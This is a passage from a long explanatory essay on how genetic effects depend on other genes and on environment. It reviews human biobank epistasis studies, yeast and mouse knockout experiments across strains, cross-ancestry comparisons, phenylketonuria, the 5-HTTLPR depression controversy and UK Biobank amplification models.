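They guarded against two kinds of false signal. To prevent phantom epistasis, they left the variant's own chromosome out of the score. To remove global epistasis, they first converted the trait to a normal distribution. They then sorted people by score into groups of about 1,000 and used the groups' average trait values to make the relation between score and trait linear. In 72 simulated traits without interactions, some of which had a built-in curve, the method produced no more false positives than expected.

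Among about 344,000 people, Ferreira and colleagues found 144 interactions affecting 52 of 97 traits. They used a threshold of P ≤ 5 × 10⁻⁸ for each trait, which should allow roughly five false positives across all 97. Of the 144 interactions, 81 also passed a threshold 97 times stricter. They then searched for the specific partners of these variants and found 38 interacting pairs, affecting 21 traits.

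Most of the 144 interactions involved blood chemistry or blood cells, and traits such as height had few or none. Height may still involve many interactions, because it probably combines many intermediate traits, and a variant that interacts with only a small part of the score is hard to detect. In simulations that included interactions, the method found 55 out of 176.

Fu, Pazokitoroudi and colleagues (2025), in *A biobank-scale test of marginal epistasis reveals genome-wide signals of polygenic interaction*, developed FAME, a test that estimates how much trait variance comes from one variant's pairwise interactions with all the others. The test doesn't require those interactions to be proportional to the other variants' own effects. They tested 15,601 variants already known to be associated with a trait and found 16 signals across 12 of 53 traits. Five of the traits had enough data in All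 of Us, an American health database, and the signals for all five replicated.

Each signal explained between 0.3% and 1.4% of its trait's variance. For one variant affecting alanine aminotransferase, the estimate was 1.0%, with a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 1.3% inferred from its P value. For the largest signal, which affects a blood fat called lipoprotein(a), the interval is about 1.0% to 1.8%. These estimates are probably a little too high because Fu and colleagues selected the strongest results. For comparison, Wainschtein and colleagues found that additive effects explained 19% of the variance in alanine aminotransferase.

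Still, in 15 of the 16 cases, the interactions explained more variance than the variant's own average effect, so a standard association study would badly understate how much these variants matter. Ferreira and colleagues recovered only five of the 16, probably in part because their test works best when a variant strengthens or weakens the whole score proportionally, which FAME does not assume.

A third search reported more interactions, but the evidence for them is weaker. In *Epistatic contributions to human traits via transcription factor mechanisms*, Roskams-Hieter, Labayle and colleagues (2025) studied nine receptors that respond to hormones and similar signals by switching genes on or off. They paired variants that change how tightly a receptor binds DNA with variants that change the amount of the receptor or its hormone. They reported 535 interactions across 768 traits at a false discovery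 rate below 5%.

That rate should limit false interactions to about 5% of those reported, on average. But they applied it separately to each pair of trait and receptor, not to the search as a whole. With 768 traits and nine receptors, there could be up to 6,912 separate searches. If none contained a real interaction, up to 5% of them, or about 346, would still produce at least one false one.

Roskams-Hieter and colleagues count 173 of the 535 interactions as replicated because the same binding site and trait also showed an interaction with a different partner variant. But they found these interactions in the same people, and some of the partner variants were correlated, so one chance pattern could appear several times. All 535 are best treated as candidates for testing in new people.

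### Blood group and a blood enzyme

Biologists had worked out the mechanism behind one of Ferreira and colleagues' pairs before geneticists noticed the interaction. The pair affects alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that doctors measure in blood to check the liver and bones. Most of the enzyme in blood comes from those organs, and less than 20% comes from the intestine.

The intestinal part is influenced by *ABO*, which determines blood group, and *FUT2*, which determines whether someone is a secretor, a person who releases blood-group molecules into saliva and other fluids. Non-secretors have about 80% less of the intestinal enzyme in their blood than secretors do. In secretors, red blood cells of groups A and AB bind this enzyme much more than cells of groups B and O do, which seems to clear it from the blood faster. Blood group therefore affects the level of the enzyme more in secretors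 than in non-secretors.

Suppose a secretor with group O has 100 units of the enzyme, 15 of them from the intestine. A non-secretor with group O then has 85 + 3 = 88 units. The group A values below are illustrative.

| | Group O | Group A | Effect of group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-secretor | 88 | 87 | −1 |
| Secretor | 100 | 94 | −6 |

The interaction term is 94 − 87 − 100 + 88 = −5, and Ferreira and colleagues' estimate is also negative.

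Suppose 80% of a population are secretors, 40% have group A and the rest have group O, and the two characteristics are independent. The average effect of group A is 0.8 × (−6) + 0.2 × (−1) = −5. Additive effects account for 96% of the variance that the two characteristics produce, and the interaction for 4%. Even so, group A lowers the enzyme six times as much in secretors as in non-secretors.

A curve could make the four numbers in the table additive, but it would also have to fit variants that change the amount of enzyme from the liver, and there is no obvious reason for their effects to depend on secretor status. This is probably why the interaction remained after Ferreira and colleagues corrected for global epistasis.

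They also found that *ABO* interacts with three other genes affecting the enzyme, *TREH*, *PIGC* and *FUT6*. *PIGC* helps make the anchors that attach the intestinal enzyme to cells, so an interaction with *ABO* is plausible, but nobody has yet shown how it works.

### What would settle the size

The human evidence supports additive models for prediction. Additive effects account for most of the narrow-sense heritability that family studies find, and Ferreira and colleagues don't expect interactions to improve genetic predictions much. The evidence for context dependence is strongest for particular variants, such as those in *ABO* and *FUT2*, whose effects clearly depend on other genes. For most variants, the searches can't distinguish an effect that is stable across genetic backgrounds from one that varies too little to detect. The choice of scale can't explain the 144 interactions that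 remained after Ferreira and colleagues straightened the curve. It could still explain most interaction in people, because their results don't show how much interaction the curve accounted for.

Hivert and colleagues concluded that estimating total interaction variance precisely would take many millions of unrelated participants. Researchers could get an answer sooner by sequencing parents and several of their children in one large study, then applying sibling regression and relatedness disequilibrium regression to the same traits. Consistently higher estimates from sibling regression would point to interactions, if researchers could rule out siblings influencing one another.

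## Whether a mutation's effect carries over to another genetic background

Researchers can delete the same gene in genetically different strains of yeast or mice, which they can't do in people. Deletions that kill one strain usually kill others too, but milder effects often differ in size between strains, and sometimes in direction.

### Scoring a double mutant

Baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, has about 6,000 genes, and under ordinary laboratory conditions it can live without any one of roughly 5,000 of them. Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016), in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, used automated crosses to build more than 23 million double mutants, each with mutations in two genes. For most nonessential genes, the mutation was a deletion. For essential genes, they used versions that fail as the temperature rises, and kept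 the cells just warm enough to weaken the gene without killing the cells.

Yeast geneticists usually expect independent mutations to multiply. If one mutation slows growth to 90% of normal and another slows it to 80%, the double mutant should grow at 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic analysis of complex genetic interactions*, define the interaction score as

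I₁₂ = f₁₂ − f₁f₂,

where f₁ and f₂ are the fitnesses of the single mutants and f₁₂ is the fitness of the double mutant, all estimated from colony size. This is the interaction term with a product in place of a sum. For mild mutations the two rules nearly agree. But if each mutation cuts growth to 40%, multiplication predicts 16% and addition predicts −20%, which is impossible.

The values below are illustrative.

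| | First mutant | Second mutant | Expected double | Observed double | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Synthetic lethality | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0 | −0.72 |
| Masking | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.8 | +0.16 |
| Suppression | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.8 | +0.35 |

Two mutations interact negatively when the double mutant grows worse than expected from the single mutants. The extreme case is synthetic lethality, in which the cell survives either mutation alone but not both. In yeast, the gene *ARO1* has strong negative interactions with two transporter genes, *BAP2* and *TAT1*. A cell without *ARO1* can't make certain amino acids, but it can import them from its surroundings. If it also lacks one of the two transporters, which bring these amino acids in, it grows much worse than the single mutants would suggest.

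Masking often occurs when two proteins belong to the same molecular machine. If losing one part disables the machine, losing a second does little further harm. A slower cell cycle can also mask a defect. Mutations in the complex that starts DNA copying slow the whole cycle, and Costanzo and colleagues suggest that the extra time lets the cell cope with a secretion defect that would otherwise have harmed it.

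In suppression, the second mutation makes a sick cell healthier. Suppose the first mutation makes an essential protein slightly unstable, so the proteasome, which breaks down faulty proteins, destroys too much of it. A second mutation that weakens the proteasome then leaves the cell with enough of the protein to grow. Costanzo and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the proteasome's positive interactions work this way.

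### One pair in 25

The team found about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions, together about 4% of the double mutants. The average gene had negative interactions with about 100 others (2% of those tested) and positive interactions with about 65 (1%). Essential genes had about five times as many interactions as nonessential ones. The negative interactions included about 10,000 synthetic lethal pairs of nonessential genes. About 1,000 yeast genes are essential on their own, but roughly 3,300 more become essential when a particular second gene is missing.

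Interactions are far more common between genes that work together. Among pairs of essential genes in the same protein complex, 63% had a negative interaction.

*Advancing Risk Gene Discovery Across the Allele Frequency Spectrum*, a 2025 review, argues that because the overall rate of interaction is low, people searching for disease genes can assume most pairs of effects simply combine, without looking for special combinations. That is sensible for two genes picked at random, but a gene's effect may still change in another strain, because strains differ at many loci at once. Suppose a deletion interacts with 3% of genes, and a second strain has altered versions of 20 genes. If the interactions are independent, the chance that the deletion interacts with at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%. With 100 altered genes it is 95%. These figures are probably too high for real strains, because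 most natural variants are much milder than deletions.

Some interactions also appear only among three genes. Kuzmin and colleagues measured these by subtracting everything that single mutants and pairs could explain:

I₁₂₃ = f₁₂₃ − f₁f₂f₃ − I₁₂f₃ − I₁₃f₂ − I₂₃f₁.

Of 195,666 triple mutants tested, 3,196 (1.6%) showed a negative three-way interaction. Among the double mutants built for comparison, 2.3% showed a negative interaction. The three-way interactions tended to be weaker than the two-way ones, and about two-thirds of them modified an existing interaction between two of the genes.

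Yeast has about 2,000 times as many possible gene triples as pairs, so three-way interactions can be rare and still outnumber pairwise ones. Kuzmin and colleagues estimate that there are about 100 million negative three-way interactions, or about 0.3% of all triples, compared with about 500,000 for pairs. The rate in their sample was higher, probably because they deliberately included many pairs of genes that already interacted.

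### The same deletion in different strains

Costanzo and colleagues mapped interactions in one strain under one set of conditions, so their map doesn't show whether a deletion has the same effect in another strain or under other conditions. For a long time, geneticists had only anecdotal evidence on this question. *The complex role of genetic background*, a 2020 review, reports that most known cases of a mutation behaving differently in another background had been found by chance or when someone moved a familiar mutation into a new strain. These cases can't be used to estimate how common such differences are.

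Dowell, Ryan and colleagues (2010), in *Genotype to Phenotype*, deleted about 5,100 genes in the yeast strain Σ1278b and compared the results with those from the standard laboratory strain, S288c. The two strains differ about as much as two people do. They found that 894 genes were essential in both strains, 44 only in Σ1278b, and 13 only in S288c. Of the genes essential in at least one strain, 6% were dispensable in the other.

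The team then asked how many other genes were responsible for these differences. They took 18 deletions that were lethal in Σ1278b but harmless in S288c, and crossed the S288c mutants with normal Σ1278b yeast. Each offspring inherits a random mixture of the two genomes. If a single other gene determined whether the deletion was lethal, about half of the offspring with the deletion would inherit the S288c version of that gene and live. No single gene explained the pattern of survival in any of the 18 cases, and even the two simplest cases seemed to involve at least two other genes. Predicting whether one of these deletions would kill a new strain would therefore require knowing the strain's alleles at several loci.

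A larger and more recent comparison gives a similar rate. Researchers took about 800 genes that are essential in S288c and tested them in 18 natural yeast isolates. They found 39 genes, or about 5%, whose importance depended on the background (*Protocol for mapping gene essentiality changes in yeast*, 2026).

Strains differ much more often in how a deletion affects growth than in whether it is lethal. Galardini, Busby and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of the genetic background on gene deletion phenotypes*, compared the effects of 3,786 gene deletions in four strains under 38 conditions. On average, 18.5% of the deletions' effects changed between two strains, and only a small fraction were the same in all four.

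Hale, Matsui and colleagues (2024) used many more backgrounds in *Genome-scale analysis of interactions between genetic perturbations and natural variation*. They crossed a laboratory strain with one from a patient and used 169 of the offspring. They reduced the activity of genes with CRISPR interference instead of deleting them. In this method, a short guide molecule directs a blocking protein to the start of a gene. Of the 1,721 genes they targeted, 787 had a clear effect on growth, and for 460 of those the effect differed between offspring.

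Those 460 genes are 27% of the genes that Hale and colleagues targeted, but 58% of the genes with a clear effect. A gene with no measurable effect in any strain is consistent only in a trivial sense, so the 58% is more useful to someone who has already found an effect and wants to know whether it holds in other strains. Earlier studies in several organisms put the share at 15% to 32% of all genes, and as high as 74% to 89% when they left out genes without a measurable effect.

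Ardell, Martsul and colleagues (2024), in *Environment-independent distribution of mutational effects emerges from microscopic epistasis*, found that even the direction of a mutation's effect often changes between strains. They put 94 mutations into 42 strains and measured growth in six environments. In each environment, 33% to 63% of the mutations sped up growth in at least one strain and slowed it in another. Most of these mutations had small effects, so a modest interaction could reverse their direction. Global epistasis explained part of the pattern, since mutations tended to help slow-growing strains and harm fast-growing ones.

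| Comparison | Backgrounds | What counted as a difference | Share that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dowell and colleagues | 2 strains | Essential in one strain only | 6% of genes essential in either |
| *Protocol for mapping gene essentiality changes in yeast* | 18 isolates | Essential in S288c but not in every isolate | 5% |
| Galardini and colleagues | 4 strains, in pairs | Change in the deletion's effect on growth | 18.5% |
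| Hale and colleagues | 169 offspring of a cross | Effect on growth varied | 58% of genes with a clear effect |
| Ardell and colleagues | 42 offspring of a cross | Helpful in one strain, harmful in another | 33% to 63% |

The percentages rise down the table mainly because the tests become more sensitive, not because the strains differ more. With enough backgrounds and precise enough measurements, researchers could probably detect some variation in almost every gene's effect. The number of detectable differences is therefore a poor guide to how wrong a prediction from one strain would be.

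The growth medium can also inflate the count of genes whose effects depend on genetic background. Caudal and colleagues surveyed natural yeast isolates in 2022 and found that a minority of genes had such effects. According to *Global genetic rewiring during compensatory evolution in the yeast polarity network* (2026), most of the variation even in that survey may have arisen because strains responded differently to an unusual medium.

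Some background effects can be explained together. Hale and colleagues found 234 places in the genome where natural variants changed the effect of reducing a gene's activity, and two-thirds of them were in four regions. If that holds in other crosses, genotyping a few loci could improve predictions for many genes. Those loci would not be enough on their own, because the team attributed about half of the genetic variation in these effects to combinations of natural variants. That estimate is rough because it is based on only 169 offspring.

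Interactions can also carry over. *Genetic suppression interactions are highly conserved across genetically diverse yeast isolates* (2025) examined 11 ways natural strains had compensated for a harmful mutation. Ten worked in all four strains tested, though often to different degrees.

### Mouse knockouts

Mouse geneticists usually study a knockout, an animal with a disabled gene, in a single inbred strain. Sittig, Palmer and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic Background Limits Generalizability of Genotype-Phenotype Relationships*, tested how far such results apply to other strains. They took males of a standard strain, C57BL/6J, with one disabled copy of either *Cacna1c* or *Tcf7l2*, and mated them with normal females from 30 inbred strains.

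Mice of an inbred strain are almost genetically identical, so the offspring of one cross differ mainly in whether they inherited the disabled copy. Comparing offspring with and without it shows its effect in one genetic background, and the 30 crosses show its effect in 30 backgrounds.

*Genetic Variants Associated With Resilience in Human and Animal Studies* reports that most effects of disabling *Cacna1c* did not generalise across the crosses. The mutations increased anxiety-related behaviour in some backgrounds and reduced it in others, so some crosses would have led researchers to opposite conclusions about the same allele. Abraham Palmer, the senior author, told the news service BioWorld that there is "no such thing as saying this gene has this effect on this phenotype".

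Two genes are too few to support such a broad claim, and yeast is a counterexample, since most of its essential genes have been essential in every strain researchers tried. The mouse study better supports a narrower warning about behaviour. Many genes and experiences influence anxiety, and an experiment in one strain can get even the direction of a mutation's effect wrong for mice in general. The crosses may also understate the variation between pure strains, because every animal got half its genome from C57BL/6J.

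Background also mattered in other mouse studies. *Rodent strain differences in sensory function and gating*, a November 2026 review, describes two studies of mice without *Fmr1*, a gene that researchers use to model autism-related traits. In both, several behavioural effects depended on the strain. The review also warns that when breeders move a disabled gene from one strain to another, some neighbouring DNA comes with it, and this DNA may cause differences that seem to come from the disabled gene.

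### When a deletion changes nothing

Deleting an important gene can have no visible effect. The simplest reason is that the genome contains a second copy. Suppose yeast grows normally when it lacks only one of two duplicate genes, but at 40% of the normal rate when it lacks both. The interaction score is 0.4 − 1 × 1 = −0.6. Someone who deleted one gene at a time would conclude that neither matters, and researchers who remove components of a neural network one at a time could make the same mistake.

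*From beer to breadboards* describes a 2020 study of duplicate genes by Charles Boone and Brenda Andrews, who helped lead the yeast interaction map. Their laboratories screened about 550,000 double mutants and 260,000 triple mutants. Triple mutants are necessary because two duplicates with the same function hide each other's interactions. If a third gene becomes important only when both copies are missing, the copies probably had the same function. By this measure, about a third of the duplicate pairs were still redundant, and the other two-thirds had taken on different functions.

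Unrelated genes can also compensate for a lost gene, and the cell may change in the process. The yeast proteins Asf1 and Cac1 both help package DNA. *Systematic triple-mutant analysis uncovers functional connectivity between pathways involved in chromosome regulation* found that when both are missing, a third protein, Rdh54, binds more strongly to the chromosomes and compensates for their absence. The experimenter is then comparing a normal cell with one that has adapted to the loss. The measured effect is only what the cell couldn't make up for, which may be much less than what the gene normally contributes.

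Evolution in the laboratory can also hide a mutation's effect. Yeast deletion strains multiply for many generations before anyone measures them, and some pick up new mutations that compensate for the missing gene. *Saturated Transposon Analysis in Yeast as a one-step method* (2025) used a technique that disrupts genes and measures growth soon afterwards. Its results suggest that studies of stored deletion strains may overestimate how many genes yeast can lose without harm.

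These explanations make different predictions for other genetic backgrounds. If a deletion is harmless because of a duplicate gene, it should become harmful in any strain where the duplicate is broken. If it is harmless because one stored strain acquired a helpful mutation, it should be harmful in almost every other strain. Some genes may also do nothing important under the conditions tested.

### Common variants on different ancestries

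The effects of common human variants seem to carry over much more consistently. Marigorta and Navarro (2013), in *High Trans-ethnic Replicability of GWAS Results Implies Common Causal Variants*, compared results for 28 diseases and found that variants' effects on the odds of disease were strongly correlated between Europeans and East Asians, even though the two groups differ in both genes and environments.

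A better comparison uses people of mixed ancestry. African Americans, for example, typically have chromosomes with long segments from African and European ancestors. The same variant can sit on an African segment in one person and a European segment in another, so geneticists can estimate its effect on each. Both estimates come from the same population, so population differences in diet or medical care can't easily distort the comparison. Hou and colleagues used this method in 2023 and found that common variants had similar effects whether they sat on African or European segments.

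Later work supports this. *Quantitative trait loci mapping of gene expression and chromatin accessibility* (2026) applied the method to cells from 97 people of mostly European and Latin American ancestry and reports that variants influencing gene activity have shared effects across the two ancestries. *Hidden structure in polygenic scores and the challenge of disentangling ancestry interactions* (2025) describes an emerging consensus that causal effects are highly correlated across ancestries. When a variant explains more of a trait in one group than another, the usual reasons are that its frequency differs or that it tracks the causal variant more closely in that group.

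This is good evidence against interactions between a variant and nearby DNA on the same segment, but weaker evidence against interactions with genes on other chromosomes. In a person of mixed ancestry, the African and European segments are in the same cells, with the same alleles everywhere else in the genome. If a variant interacts with nearby DNA, its effect should therefore differ between the two ancestries. If it interacts with a gene on another chromosome, its effect will vary from person to person, but its average effect can still be nearly equal on African and European segments.

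Whole populations differ in their distant genes too, but only in how common each variant is. In the plants from the beginning, one variant adds 4 cm on its own and 7 cm alongside a second. If 30% of one population carries the second variant and 60% of another does, the first variant's average effects are 4.9 cm and 5.8 cm. The averages differ by only 0.9 cm, even though the second variant changes the effect by 3 cm in an individual plant. Geneticists could therefore see a high correlation between effects across ancestries even if many variants had noticeably different effects in different people.

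### Why strong mutations look less stable

Deletions and common variants seem to differ in how well their effects carry over to other genetic backgrounds. One reason is that a deletion study measures an effect in one background at a time, while a human association study averages over thousands of backgrounds before anyone compares the results.

The size of a mutation's effect also matters, because the product of two small effects is even smaller. A natural variant that slows growth by 2% would change a 30% deletion effect by 0.6 percentage points, but a 0.2% mutation effect by only 0.004 points. In both cases, the change is 2% of the mutation's own effect. Hale and colleagues found more variation across backgrounds for more harmful mutations, though some of it was measurement noise, since strains that grow badly are harder to count. Size alone explains why interactions with deletions are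 easier to detect, but it doesn't show that small effects are proportionally more stable.

A deletion's effect may still vary more across genetic backgrounds, relative to its size, because a deletion pushes the cell far from its normal state. Thresholds and failing backups matter more there, and the approximation behind the product rule is less reliable.

Natural selection has also acted on common variants but not on laboratory deletions, and an allele that is disastrous in a fair number of backgrounds is unlikely to become common. Boocock, Crisman and colleagues (2026), in *Genome-scale base editing reveals the functional effects of variants in yeast*, measured how 308,461 variants affected growth and found significant effects for 18,009, nearly all harmful. Variants that altered a protein and caused large growth defects were less likely to occur in natural populations. Selection is therefore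 a reason to expect common variants to be safer to generalise from, but this applies to large harms. A mild effect could vary a good deal between backgrounds without selection removing the allele.

### Measuring how far one result carries

To find out how often a result from one background generalises, researchers would need to test deletions and ordinary natural variants in the same way. Base editing, which Boocock and colleagues used to change individual DNA letters, makes this feasible in yeast. Researchers could introduce a random sample of both kinds of mutation into, say, 50 natural isolates and grow them all in the same medium.

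The useful result would be the ratio, for each mutation, of the standard deviation of its true effect across strains to the size of its average effect. Researchers would need repeated measurements to separate real variation from noise. With a ratio of 0.1, a result from one strain would usually be within 20% of the average. With a ratio of 1 and normally distributed effects, about one strain in six would show an effect opposite in direction to the average. If deletions and common variants had similar ratios, most of the apparent conflict between the yeast and human evidence would come from how researchers measure effects. If deletions had much higher ratios, geneticists would have good reason to trust the effects of common variants to carry over to other backgrounds more than those of deletions.

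## Whether a gene's effect carries over to another environment

Yeast geneticists usually compare strains in the same medium, so that only the genes differ. Other researchers keep the genes the same and change the environment. They describe the results with the norms of reaction that Lewontin wanted. A norm of reaction is a line on a graph that shows one genotype's trait in each environment. Gene–environment interaction means that the lines for different genotypes are not parallel.

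### Parallel, diverging and crossing lines

Suppose variety A grows to 50 cm in dry soil and 100 cm in wet soil, and variety B grows to 55 cm in dry soil. The table gives three possible heights for B in wet soil.

| Pattern | B's height in wet soil | B's lead in dry soil | B's lead in wet soil | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 105 cm | 5 cm | 5 cm | 0 |
| Diverging | 110 cm | 5 cm | 10 cm | 5 cm |
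| Crossing | 95 cm | 5 cm | −5 cm | −10 cm |

Which variety is taller changes only when the lines cross, and the size of the interaction term doesn't show whether they do. If B reached 120 cm in wet soil, the term would be 15 cm and B would still be taller in both soils. The diverging lines become parallel on a logarithmic scale, because wet soil doubles the height of both varieties. Crossing lines still cross on any scale that keeps the heights in the same order.

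Someone who tests the plants only in dry soil finds B 5 cm ahead in all three cases and can't tell them apart. Testing several environments may not help if they are too similar. Lewontin mentions enzymes that work best at different temperatures in different genotypes. Suppose the enzyme's activity is 100 − (T − 20)² in one genotype and 100 − (T − 26)² in another, where T is the temperature in °C. Between 17 and 21 °C the first genotype leads, by 72 units at 17 °C and 24 at 21 °C. The curves cross at 23 °C, and at 29 °C the second genotype leads by 72.

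According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability*, many evolutionary biologists assume that gene–environment interaction contributes little to the variance of a trait. That may often be true, but the lines that plot each genotype's trait value against the environment can cross without adding much variance if nearly everyone lives in environments on the same side of the crossing.

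### Diets, cages and laboratories

People with phenylketonuria inherit two faulty copies of the gene for an enzyme that breaks down phenylalanine, an amino acid found in protein. If they eat an ordinary diet, phenylalanine builds up in their blood and brain. This causes irreversible intellectual disability, according to *The complete European guidelines on phenylketonuria*. In the 1950s, Bickel showed that a diet low in phenylalanine could prevent the worst of the damage if it began early. Guthrie's test then made newborn screening possible, as *Can untreated PKU patients escape from intellectual disability?* recounts.

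The review *Intelligence quotient scores among early-treated phenylketonuria patients* found eleven studies that reported overall IQ scores for children with the condition. The averages ranged from 94.0 to 104.0, and eight of the eleven were below the standard average of 100. So the same genotype has a severe effect on an ordinary diet and at most a small average effect on a low-phenylalanine diet. Phenylketonuria is an unusually easy case, because biochemists know what the enzyme does and could work out which part of the environment to change.

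Nobody had identified such a mechanism for the maze-learning rats that Cooper and Zubek studied in 1958. Breeders had selected one line for making few errors in mazes and another for making many, and had raised both in ordinary cages. Cooper and Zubek raised rats from each line either in bare cages with only a food box and a water pan, or in enriched cages with ramps, slides, mirrors and balls.

| Average errors | Bare cage | Ordinary cage | Enriched cage |
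|---|---|---|---|
| "Bright" line | 169.7 | 117.0 | 111.3 |
| "Dull" line | 169.6 | 164.0 | 119.7 |
| Difference | −0.1 | 47.0 | 8.4 |

The 47-error gap in ordinary cages almost vanished in the other two kinds of cage. Of the variance among these six averages, the rats' line accounts for 13%, the cage for 72% and the interaction for 15%. If the experiment had used only ordinary cages, the line would have accounted for all the variance between the averages. Perhaps the gap was largest there because breeders had selected the rats for how well they performed after growing up in such cages.

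Cooper and Zubek suggested that a rat's brain needs a certain amount of stimulation to develop well, and that the dull line needs more. On their account, bare cages provide too little for either line, ordinary cages enough for the bright line only, and enriched cages enough for both. The effects of line and cage could then simply add up to a hidden quantity, which an S-shaped curve converts into maze errors. This model can't be tested with the data, which consist of six averages, one for each line in each type of cage. The model also has six adjustable numbers, namely the curve's upper and lower limits, a starting level, one effect for the line and two for the cages.

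In *Genetics of Mouse Behavior* (1999), Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek asked whether mice of the same genotype would still behave differently from place to place if researchers made the environments as similar as they could. Laboratories in Albany, Edmonton and Portland each tested 128 mice from the same eight genotypes. They matched the equipment, food, bedding and cage-cleaning days, and started the tests on the same morning.

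The table shows the share of variance each factor would explain if it were the only one in the experiment, so the rows need not add up to 100%.

| Behaviour | Genotype | Laboratory | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled in an open arena | 60% | 16% | 6% |
| Entries into the arms of a raised maze | 39% | 33% | 21% |
| Time in the maze's open arms (a measure of anxiety) | 8% | 21% | 7% |
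| Alcohol drunk | 48% | None detected | None detected |

Large differences between strains were mostly consistent across laboratories. C57BL/6J mice were very active in every laboratory, and A/J mice were not. Small differences were less consistent. One of the eight genotypes was a knockout that lacked a particular serotonin receptor. Compared with normal mice of the same strain, these mice were more active in the raised maze in Portland, no different in Edmonton and, if anything, less active in Albany. Crabbe and colleagues could not identify the cause, but some differences in conditions between the laboratories remained despite their efforts. For example, the experimenter in Edmonton was allergic to mice and wore a respirator.

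Chance could easily have produced the knockout difference in Portland and not in the other laboratories, since the P value was 0.02, in one of several tests, with 16 mice per group. The interactions across all eight genotypes are better supported, and a later study by Wahlsten and colleagues also found interactions between genotype and laboratory. MacKay and Anholt (2007) report that the interaction in that study averaged 17% of the main effects for activity and 18% for alcohol preference.

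### The serotonin transporter and stress

A much more famous interaction turned out to be unreliable. In 2003, Caspi and colleagues reported on 847 New Zealanders and 5-HTTLPR, a stretch of DNA that influences how much serotonin transporter a cell makes. According to *Depression research*, they found that stresses such as divorce or losing a job were more likely to lead to depression in people who carried the short version of 5-HTTLPR.

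Many teams tried to replicate the finding, and analyses that combined their results disagreed. According to *Individual biological sensitivity to environmental influences*, analyses of 5 and 14 studies found no interaction, while a 2014 analysis of 81 studies found one with P = 0.0000009. Another analysis, covering 51,449 people, found an odds ratio of 1.18. But if researchers publish positive results more readily than negative ones, combining more published studies only makes a false result look more certain. A collaboration that reanalyzed each study's original data doubted whether there was any interaction.

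In 2019, Border and colleagues tested 18 popular candidate genes for depression, using data from the UK Biobank and an international psychiatric consortium. They found no support for an effect of 5-HTTLPR, either on its own or in interaction with childhood abuse (*Vitamin D moderates the interaction between 5-HTTLPR and childhood abuse*). *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders* summarises the result for all 18 genes as "little evidence of any relationship" with depression.

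Interactions are especially prone to false positives because they are hard to measure. Suppose a study divides N people equally among four groups, with or without a variant and with or without stress, and the trait has variance σ² within each group. The variant's average effect is the difference between the averages of two halves of the sample, so its estimate has variance 4σ²/N. The interaction estimate combines four group averages, each based on N/4 people, so its variance is 16σ²/N. Detecting an interaction as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many people as detecting the average effect, and detecting one half as large takes sixteen times as many.

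Small studies also find mostly false interactions when real ones are rare. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 proposed interactions are real, and each study has a 20% chance of detecting a real one at P < 0.05. The studies will find about 2 real interactions and 50 false ones.

Border and colleagues' result doesn't rule out every role for 5-HTTLPR. *Vitamin D moderates the interaction between 5-HTTLPR and childhood abuse*, as its title indicates, proposes that the interaction depends on a third factor. But each added condition divides the sample further, so testing such a claim requires more people than testing the simpler one that failed.

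### When an environment multiplies every effect

Biobank researchers now mostly test whether the effects of all common variants change together, instead of picking one gene and one stress. The simplest change is amplification, in which an environment multiplies every genetic effect by the same factor. If three alleles change a trait by 1, 2 and −3 units in one environment, they might change it by 1.5, 3 and −4.5 in another. If each genotype's trait value is plotted across the two environments, the lines diverge but don't cross, so a polygenic score would rank people in the same order in both.

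Durvasula and Price (2023), in *Distinct explanations underlie gene-environment interactions in the UK Biobank*, separate amplification from changes in particular variants with a model that amounts to

y = (1 + αE)g + (1 + κE)e + E(γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …).

Here E is the measured environment, such as hours of television, g is the sum of ordinary genetic effects, and e is everything else that affects the trait. The number α measures how strongly E amplifies genetic effects, and κ measures how strongly it amplifies e. Each x is the number of copies of a variant that a person carries, and each γ is the change in that variant's own effect.

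They distinguish three cases:

- **Variant-specific change.** Some of the γ values are not zero. The variants' effects in the two environments then have a genetic correlation below 1.
- **Genetic amplification.** Only α matters, or α and κ differ. If the genetic variance is 30 and the rest is 70, heritability is 30%. Doubling every genetic effect raises the genetic variance to 120, and heritability to 120/190, or 63%.
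- **Proportional amplification.** α and κ are equal. Doubling everything gives 120/400, which is still 30%.

If an environment amplifies every variant's effect by the same proportion, the result is close to a change of units, and measuring the trait on a different scale might remove it. Changes that differ between variants challenge an additive model more strongly, because they can alter which of two people has the higher genetic value.

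Durvasula and Price tested 33 traits and diseases against 10 environmental variables, using data from an average of 325,000 people. Of the 330 combinations, 19 showed variant-specific change, 28 showed genetic amplification and 15 showed proportional amplification. In the 19 with variant-specific change, the genetic correlation between environments still averaged 0.95. White blood cell counts in smokers and non-smokers, for example, had a correlation of 0.95. The lowest was 0.85, for asthma in people who watched the most television and those who watched the least. Averaged over all the traits, variant-specific change explained 0.27% of the variance, genetic amplification 2.6% and proportional amplification 0.13%, compared with 29% for the additive effects of common variants.

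The 2.6% is probably too high as a measure of biological interaction. Much of it comes from diseases, which Durvasula and Price analysed as either present or absent. For type 2 diabetes, they estimated that the interaction with alcohol consumption explained 18% of the variance. The disease affected 6% of people at one extreme of alcohol consumption and 3% at the other. Under the liability-threshold model, a variant that slightly raises everyone's liability by the same amount changes the risk about 1.75 times as much in the first group as in the second, even with no interaction in liability. In the published version (2025), Durvasula and Price also warn that scale effects complicate the results for diseases.

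The environmental variables, such as drinking, smoking and watching television, are also slightly heritable. Common variants explain an average of 6% of the variation in the ten variables. Some of the interactions could therefore be between genes, though Durvasula and Price think this unlikely because the percentages are low.

The kind of change an environment causes may depend on where it acts. According to the essay *Gene-environment interactions*, a factor that modifies one gene directly should change only that gene's effect, while one that acts on a broad process such as metabolism should amplify genetic and environmental effects together. The hypothesis is sensible, but nobody has yet tested it across many environments.

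### Polygenic scores in different circumstances

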